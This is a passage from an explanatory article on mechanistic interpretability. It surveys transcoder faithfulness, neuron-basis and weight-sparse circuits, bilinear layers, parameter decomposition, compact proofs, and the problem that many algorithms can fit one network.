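Each head's term is called its head loading. Without transcoders, effects that pass through MLP layers are not linear, so the edges that represent them may apply only to the prompt being studied.

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers had expected it to work out the banana's colour and compare that with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right for a banana, and another group did so when it was wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer to "No". The same heads also distinguished $18 + 5 = 23$ from $18 + 6 = 23$.

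The heads' raw weights supported this account. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive in the heads that detect a fit and mostly negative in those that detect a clash. That check uses no learned features, so it can't be an artefact of the SAEs.

The method explains attention scores rather than attention patterns. A head may attend to a word because every other word scored badly, and the largest terms in the chosen word's score won't show this. The team also had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads to change the model's answer about Aunt Sally. They suspect later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending.

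*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead divides the space of queries and keys into low-rank parts. It too assigns shares of the attention score to features, and it measures how much of the score remains unexplained.

### Right answers by a different route

A transcoder learns to match a layer's outputs, but it may compute them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network whose computation is known. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it has to detect when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer computes

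$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1). \end{aligned}$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer computes $\text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only if the two values in each pair differ.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four input combinations whose answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. Four others detected cases where one of the pairs matched. A graph built from this transcoder would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, but the real network no longer produces the answer when the connection between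 its two layers is cut.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, so writing to extra layers adds little to the penalty. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 have a total length of 4. Cross-layer transcoders therefore tend to move computation into early features.

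Indirect evidence suggests the same tendency in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, the contributions to the top logit came almost entirely from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, but with separate transcoders they came from layers at all depths. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so we can't tell how much of the difference is error.

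Readers of the post questioned how much this matters. One argued that an unfaithful imitation is a problem only if it predicts wrongly on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on numbers other than 1 and −1. The researchers replied that two procedures can give the same outputs on all inputs but compute them differently, as repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school do for whole numbers. Matching a model's outputs is therefore not enough to learn whether it reasons or looks up an answer.

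Ameisen and colleagues knew of the risk. In the Copenhagen example, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, and the cross-layer version hid this. To guard against such errors, they check each graph by intervening on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The local replacement model and the original responded in similar directions one layer after a change to the activations, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The match worsened considerably over further layers, so the checks support individual short steps better than whole chains.

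*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes the related criticism that transcoders have a different mathematical form from the network, so it is hard to relate their features to the weights that perform the computation.

### Features that split, and features that are missing

Larger transcoders reproduce the original more accurately, but their features also become more specific, which is known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature for saying that word. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had narrower features.

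Splitting can also cause a general feature to miss some of the cases it appears to cover. If specific features cover New York and Los Angeles, a feature for American cities may stay inactive on those two. A reader who labels it "American cities" will then wrongly expect it to be active on them.

The team responded by grouping related features by hand into "supernodes". This makes graphs readable, but it takes time and lets the researcher's expectations influence the result. They tried automatic grouping, but no method worked well enough. They suggest that future dictionaries should hold broad and narrow features together, as "Matryoshka" SAEs try to do.

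Error terms can hide the most important part of a computation. In one case, a request for malware had scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model recognised the request. Text like this is rare in training, and people most want explanations for unusual inputs.

Inactive features can also matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when it recognises a name. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why these features are off, but a graph of active features leaves them out. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which worked because they already had a hypothesis to test.

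### Circuits in the original neurons

All these difficulties come from replacing the neurons, which researchers do because single neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and the AI research lab Transluce question whether this is as serious an obstacle as researchers had assumed.

They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also disabled the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. A perfect circuit preserves the whole preference in the first test and leaves none in the second.

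Earlier comparisons used the MLP layer's output, after $W_{\text{out}}$ has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves, which have a privileged basis. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller, nearly as small as those made of SAE features.

RelP, a better way of choosing the neurons, closed the remaining gap. It runs the original model, then works backwards to estimate each neuron's effect, treating attention patterns, normalisation and part of the activation function as constants. It needs one backward pass, while the standard method needed ten in this set-up and gave noisier estimates. About 200 neurons chosen this way were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. The neurons also reproduce the layer exactly, so there are no error terms.

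They then repeated an Anthropic test by asking the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The program found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed groups for Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital and saying "Austin", similar to the groups Anthropic had found in Claude. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. For most questions in a set of 50 like this one, changing a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

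Ameisen and colleagues had also tried neurons, and found them much worse than transcoder features on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison discarded all neurons below a threshold instead of applying the same gradient-based tracing to every neuron. But their own measurements compare neurons with SAEs, not cross-layer transcoders, and subject-verb agreement is a simple task. The results show that a small set of neurons can control a behaviour, but not that each neuron has one meaning. For example, one of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston.

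Arora and colleagues say that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them. Transcoders have the same problem. Since neurons don't have to be trained separately and involve no approximation, these results are a good reason to try neurons first and to train a replacement only if it explains something they don't.

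### Training with nearly all weights at zero

Another option is to train the model itself to be readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using GPT-2-style models that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages representations that spread a concept over many coordinates.

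The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program removed as many parts of the model as it could while keeping the loss at a target level. It removed a part by replacing its activation with an average. On average, about one-sixteenth as many connections remained as in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss.

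The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, working out by hand what every part did. A channel here is one coordinate of a vector such as a key, a value or the residual stream.

| Task | Main parts of the circuit | Connections between these parts and the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |
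| Counting nested brackets | 6 channels | 283 |

To close a string, the model uses one neuron that detects quotation marks of either kind and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. This uses nine of the 41 connections. Because there are so few other connections, Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit from the weights alone. They think this is unlikely for the bracket circuit, whose minor parts have a further 1,217 connections.

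The researchers used the bracket circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The model must decide whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. In 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. But two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is lower than the average for one in 10. The researchers correctly predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list twice. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may use a similar method.

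Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. GPUs run only slightly faster when zeros are scattered through the weights. Making a model sparser at a fixed size made it worse at predicting code, while making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits. The team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model, but hope to build a readable model about as capable as GPT-3.

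To learn about existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before each attention and MLP layer. In part of the training, they ran one model up to a bridge, switched to the other from there, and rewarded outputs close to the dense model's.

They then changed one channel in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense model. Changing a channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to choose the wrong mark. Changing a channel for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The sparse channels therefore correspond to something that the dense model uses, at least in these two chosen cases in four-layer models, but this does not show that the two models contain the same circuit.

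Even when a circuit is small, its weights can contribute differently to other circuits, so *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one at a time. It tests a sparse model from OpenAI's project, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models.

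### Bilinear layers

Sparse weights make an MLP layer easier to follow, but its activation function still prevents us from multiplying it out. Bilinear layers remove that obstacle. Many newer models, including Llama, already use gated MLP layers, which multiply two sets of neuron values together:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}} \left( g(Wx) \odot Vx \right).$$

A bilinear layer leaves out the activation function $g$. It isn't linear, because it still multiplies numbers that depend on the input, but every output is a sum of products of two input coordinates. Suppose we want to know how far the output points in some direction $u$, such as the direction that raises the logit of "Austin". If $w_n$ and $v_n$ are the rows of $W$ and $V$ for neuron $n$, and $c_n$ is how far that neuron's output vector points along $u$, then

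$$u \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_n c_n (w_n \cdot x)(v_n \cdot x) = x^\top B_u\, x, \qquad B_u = \tfrac12 \sum_n c_n \left( w_n v_n^\top + v_n w_n^\top \right).$$

The matrix $B_u$ plays much the same role as $W_{QK}$ in an attention score. If $x$ is a sum of features, the output splits exactly into one term for each pair of features. This holds for any input and doesn't require training a dictionary or freezing activations.

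Because $B_u$ is symmetric, we can also split it into perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, whose effects simply add up. A layer with one neuron that computes $x_1 x_2$ has

$$B_u = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

If the inputs are 3 and 2, the two terms are 6.25 and −0.25, which add up to 6. The first direction responds when the inputs have the same sign and the second when they have opposite signs. If only a few eigenvalues are large, their directions describe nearly all of the layer's effect on that output.

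This description, written out in full, is again much larger than the one a computer would run. A bilinear layer with GPT-2 small's dimensions has 7.1 million weights. The matrices $B_u$, one for each of the 768 output coordinates, contain 227 million numbers in total, even if we count each symmetric pair of entries only once. A researcher can avoid writing out most of these numbers by choosing a few output directions to study.

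The products also involve more input coordinates with each layer. Two bilinear layers in a row can produce products of four coordinates, and 12 can produce products of 4,096, before counting attention or normalisation. The algebra makes single layers easy to analyse, but it doesn't give a short description of a deep network. It also doesn't apply exactly to gated models such as Llama, which still have the activation function.

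## Choosing between descriptions that compute the same thing

Equivalent descriptions of a network all give the same output, so we can't choose between them on correctness. Engineers rank them by how much time and memory a machine needs to run them, and interpretability researchers rank them by how much effort a person needs to understand them. Elhage and colleagues expected the most efficient description to differ from the easiest to understand, though one description could be both.

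Faster descriptions tend to be more readable, because machines and people both do better with less to process. For example, folding the gains of RMSNorm into the next matrix removes a step for both. If speed and readability were unrelated, the fastest of 1,000 descriptions would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of also being the most readable. Their connection makes a match more likely, but each reason for it holds only up to a point.

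Sparsity should make a description both more interpretable and more efficient, since readers can ignore the inactive parts and hardware doesn't have to compute them. Current GPUs gain little efficiency from the zeros in weight-sparse transformers, but chips that could skip zeros with little overhead would presumably gain more.

Reusing a part can make a description more efficient, but it can make the description either easier or harder to understand. Squaring a number three times gives its eighth power with three multiplications instead of seven, and this is easy to follow because each step does the same thing. A neuron in superposition is reused for unrelated features, so the layer needs fewer neurons, but the neuron is harder to interpret. Having few parts makes a description easier to understand only if the parts are simple. A person can't read a single enormous matrix, even though it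 is only one part.

Training may also bring the two rankings closer by favouring the short, general algorithms that people look for when explaining a behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper, suggests that a network may settle on such algorithms when it has to generalise from limited data. It cites evidence that some networks first memorise answers and gradually replace them with a method that generalises. But this affects which algorithm the network learns, not how the weights express it, so a network could still carry out a simple algorithm in coordinates that no one can read.

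### Exact descriptions that explain nothing

A table of answers can exactly describe any function with finitely many inputs. For sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the table has 10,000 entries, and looking one up takes a single memory read. The table is correct and fast, but it doesn't show how to carry digits and doesn't cover 100 + 7. A table can still be the right explanation of a particular network. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to look up pairs of final digits, and the evidence for this comes from its internal features, not its answers.

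A network of ReLU neurons also has an exact description as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a formula. Each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once we know which neurons are on, everything else is linear. For example, the network

$$y = \text{ReLU}(a - b) + \text{ReLU}(b - a)$$

needs only one question. If $a$ is greater than $b$, the answer is $a - b$, and otherwise it is $b - a$. Here the tree is easier to read than the network.

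An MLP layer with ReLU can be rewritten as a decision tree that tests which neurons are active and then applies a single linear map, but the tree grows quickly with the size of the layer. If a layer as large as one in GPT-2 small used ReLU instead of GELU, its 3,072 neurons could divide the 768-dimensional input space into more than $10^{748}$ regions, each with its own linear map. For one input, the tree needs about 2.9 million multiplications, compared with 4.7 million for the ordinary layer, but no computer could store the whole tree. A person following one route through it would have to read 3,072 inequalities, each about a weighted sum of 768 numbers, and these are the same weighted sums that the original neurons compute.

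We can also describe a language model as a linear map, one text at a time. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scales, as in path expansion. GELU multiplies each neuron's input by a number that depends on that input, so we can freeze this number too. The final residual stream is then exactly

$$x_{\text{final}} = \sum_j J_j\, e_j + c,$$

where $e_j$ is the starting vector at position $j$, $J_j$ is a matrix and $c$ collects the biases. For a ten-token text in GPT-2 small, the ten matrices contain 5.9 million numbers. They may be useful for studying that text, but they change with every new one, and the rule for finding them contains all the nonlinear steps that needed explaining. In the same sense, $x^2$ is a linear function of $x$ whose slope happens to be $x$.

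Matching the output on a single input is also very easy. For any input $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top / \|x\|^2$ turns one into the other. If $x = (1, 2)$ and $y = (5, 0)$, the matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

whatever network produced $y$.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies this argument to parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components so that only a few are needed on any one input. Suppose someone creates a separate component for each text in the training data and chooses its weights so that it gives the right output on that text. They add a last component equal to the original weights minus all the others. The components then add up to the original weights, only one is needed for each text, and every output is correct. Yet the result is a lookup table written as weights, and someone could make it without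 knowing anything about the network's internals.

Suppose the network is $y = 3x$ and the data points are $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. Each data point's component has weight 3, so the last component has weight $3 - 6 = -3$.

| Components in use | Total weight | Output for $x = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The one for $x = 1$ | 3 | 3 |
| The ones for $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ | 6 | 6 |
| The one for $x = 1$ and the last | 0 | 0 |
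| All three | 3 | 3 |

The output is right if we remove all the unneeded components or none of them, but wrong if we remove only one. The paper therefore requires that the output stay the same when we remove any combination of the unneeded components, wholly or partly. A single component of weight 3 passes this test. The test also lets us combine explanations, because if we keep every component needed for either of two texts, the output is still right on both.

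The paper's own decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model is only partly robust to having parts removed. The researchers searched for the most damaging removals and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. The researchers think a better decomposition could be much more robust, but they don't want complete robustness. A thorough search can add up tiny amounts of interference from parts that hardly matter, and a description that had to include all of those parts would be much longer. They don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which removals someone would realistically make.

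### Short descriptions

One way to exclude lookup tables is to prefer the description that takes the fewest bits to write down, counting everything a reader would need. Suppose a network represents 100 shapes in each of 100 colours. One dictionary has a feature for every combination, such as "red circle", and another has separate features for colours and shapes.

| | Combined features | Separate features |
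| --- | --- | --- |
| Features in the dictionary | 10,000 | 200 |
| Features active per object | 1 | 2 |
| Bits to specify one object | 13.3 | 6.6 + 6.6 = 13.3 |

Minimising only the number of active features would lead to the combined dictionary. Minimising description length leads to the separate features, because specifying an object takes the same number of bits with either dictionary and the separate one is 50 times smaller. Including the dictionary in the description length therefore discourages the kind of feature splitting that affects transcoders.

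The difficulty is deciding what to describe. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, transcoders and similar methods are used to find short descriptions of a network's activations, while parameter decomposition is used to find short descriptions of the weights that matter on each input. Researchers want a short description of the computation itself, including its nonlinear steps, but neither approach directly measures the length of such a description.

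For example, parameter decomposition limits each piece of a weight matrix to rank one, in the hope that such a piece is simple. But consider

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

If the first input coordinate is active only on French text and the second only on computer code, these are two unrelated jobs. Their sum still has rank one, so the limit doesn't separate them. The researchers saw signs of this in their results, where some pieces seemed to do one job when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They added a penalty that grows a little faster than the number of inputs on which a piece matters, which favours splitting the piece. They say the penalty worked well enough, but there is still no principled, general measure of how simple a component's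 computation is.

An attribution graph shows how strongly one piece influenced another on a given text, but it isn't a full description, because nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

Even a perfect measure of a description's length wouldn't measure its readability. A compressed file of a novel is much shorter than the novel but harder to read. Length doesn't measure speed either, since a few lines of code can specify a billion digits of π but take a long time to produce them. Ranking descriptions by length therefore gives a third ordering, which sometimes agrees with the rankings by readability and speed.

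### Short proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) evaluate an explanation of a network by the proofs it makes possible. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without testing every input, and better understanding should allow shorter proofs.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

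The longest proof runs the model on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) sequences. A shorter one separates the direct path, the QK circuit and the OV circuit, as in path expansion. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses the results to bound the model's accuracy on the rest. Even shorter proofs use the account of what the head does.

| Proof | Estimated operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
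| --- | --- | --- |
| Test every sequence | $2^{47}$, or 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check each path separately | $2^{25}$, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of the head | $2^{21}$, or 2.1 million | 70.2% |

Every row uses the same models, whose true average accuracy is 99.9%. The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation leaves out some of what the weights do, and a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever is left out. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model. They also found suggestive evidence that, for proofs of the same length, more faithful explanations give better guarantees.

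Worst-case assumptions become a serious problem in larger networks. If the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5 over its nearest rival, and one unexplained part can change that lead by at most 3, the right answer is certain to win. With two such parts, the lead could change by as much as 6, so the right answer is no longer guaranteed to win, even if the real changes are usually tiny and partly cancel. These unexplained changes can accumulate in many places in a deep network. Gross and colleagues call them "structureless errors" and consider their accumulation a key challenge.

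MLP layers were another obstacle, because a proof that treats the layer as a black box requires running it on many inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers that add numbers as on a clock face, where 8 + 7 is 3. They found that the MLP layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. With four rectangles, for instance, the area under $x^2$ between 0 and 1 comes to about 0.328, compared with the true value of about 0.333. Using this description, they could aim to compute a useful bound on the layer's behaviour in time proportional to its number of parameters.

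Proof length is attractive because anyone can count it, but it still measures a computer's work, in checking a network instead of running it. It also requires a formal definition of success, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for giving a helpful answer.

### Many explanations for one network

Most researchers test explanations by intervening on the network. In one such test, they find neurons that seem to hold an intermediate result of a proposed algorithm. They then replace the neurons' values with the values those neurons have on another input, and compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction.

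The XOR function is 1 when exactly one of its inputs $A$ and $B$ is 1. One algorithm for it is "$A$ or $B$, and not both". On the input (1, 1) the answer is 0. If we replace the value of "both" with its value on (0, 1), which is 0, the answer becomes 1. If a network uses this algorithm, making the same replacement in the neurons that hold "both" should also change the network's output to 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct.

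Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined whether tests like this rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons, which made it small enough to search almost exhaustively. They first looked for circuits that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is deleted, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

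They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. One algorithm computes "$A$ or $B$, and not both", and the other computes "$A$ and not $B$, or $B$ and not $A$", which gives the same answers but has different intermediate results. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

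As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

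Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring sparse circuits would be enough to choose between descriptions. A different algorithm may need only one more neuron, which is a weak reason to reject it.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for language models in one respect. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so many accounts fit it, while language has far more inputs on which a wrong account can fail. Some of the circuits may also be compatible. If two neurons both compute XOR and either one is enough to produce the output, deleting either leaves a perfect circuit, but a complete description would include both. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why it would.

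Different networks can have different circuits for the same task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. All had learned to track with 100% accuracy whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. The study tested every set of hidden units in each network and found that the smallest set that carried this information had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Each of these results may be correct for its own network.

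Getting different answers for a single network is more worrying. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with others that have the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. In that case, the circuit partly reflects the choice of examples.

### When any mapping is allowed

The search for XOR circuits used the network's original neurons, but trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons. In one task, a network must decide whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, earlier work found no groups of neurons that held these comparisons in a trained network, but found the comparisons after rotating the hidden layer's coordinates.

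*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we allow arbitrarily flexible changes of coordinates, not just rotations, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

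Suppose a hidden layer consists of one number, which takes the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the four inputs to XOR. Because each input has its own number, an unrestricted map between the network and the algorithm can be a lookup table that assigns each number whatever intermediate results the algorithm requires. When an intervention changes one of those results, the map can return a hidden state that makes the rest of the network give the desired output.

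Experiments have found such maps in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, flexible nonlinear maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy in networks with random, untrained weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on the "Mary and John" task, using an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. They obtained perfect interchange accuracy with untrained models of every size they tried, although the two smallest models can't do the task even after training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map fitted the algorithm to the model almost perfectly throughout training.

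Scores from linear maps tracked the 410-million-parameter model's actual ability much more closely. That seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself. The researchers know of no principled compromise between allowing only linear maps, which could miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and allowing any map, which makes the test meaningless.

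*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, because some of them link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, a flexible linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided the task is demanding enough to expose false matches.

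Another response is to require more than matching outputs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions may not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition gives each variable a separate block of the network. This makes the claim more specific but doesn't solve the problem by itself, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem already uses separate blocks after the change of coordinates.

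Their results suggest that it is useful to test a map on examples it wasn't trained on, because a map that works only on its training examples has probably memorised them. When they trained a map on some names in the "Mary and John" task and tested it on others, its accuracy was low.

### Predicting and editing

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* replies to Sutter and colleagues by separating implementation from explanation. It accepts that a network implements an algorithm if some map, however strange, makes them correspond. But a good explanation should also help someone predict what the network will do in untested cases.

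Its example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are both the same or both different. If the child really represents sameness, the skill should carry over to arrows pointing up or down. If it doesn't, the explanation that the child represents sameness was wrong or too broad, even though it fitted every earlier answer. For language models, the paper cites work in which researchers located an algorithm's variables using only linear maps. This helped them predict whether a model would succeed on unusual versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

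Editing is a more practical test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* identifies a piece of a language model's weights that matters when the model is about to complete an emoticon. Changing that piece's output by hand to favour the letter "o" made the model more likely to write "o" there. The paper compares this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to the weights from examples and doesn't require understanding them.

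With only ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the nearby text less than the hand edit did, but it disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers deliberately chose a favourable case for their method, though they also tried only the simplest kind of edit. Knowing what the piece did let them make a targeted change without any training, but trained adjustments can work better without explaining anything. A successful edit is therefore evidence that a description is useful, but weaker evidence that it is the most explanatory one.

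Both tests depend on what someone wants to do, so they may favour different descriptions for different tasks. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. Similarly, someone running GPT-2 needs the stacked attention matrices, while someone removing a head needs the sum over heads. Both descriptions can be right because they follow from the same weights by algebra.

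Some disagreements between accounts of a network can still be settled by experiment. If one account implies that deleting a neuron will change the answer and another implies that it won't, deleting the neuron will show which one is wrong.
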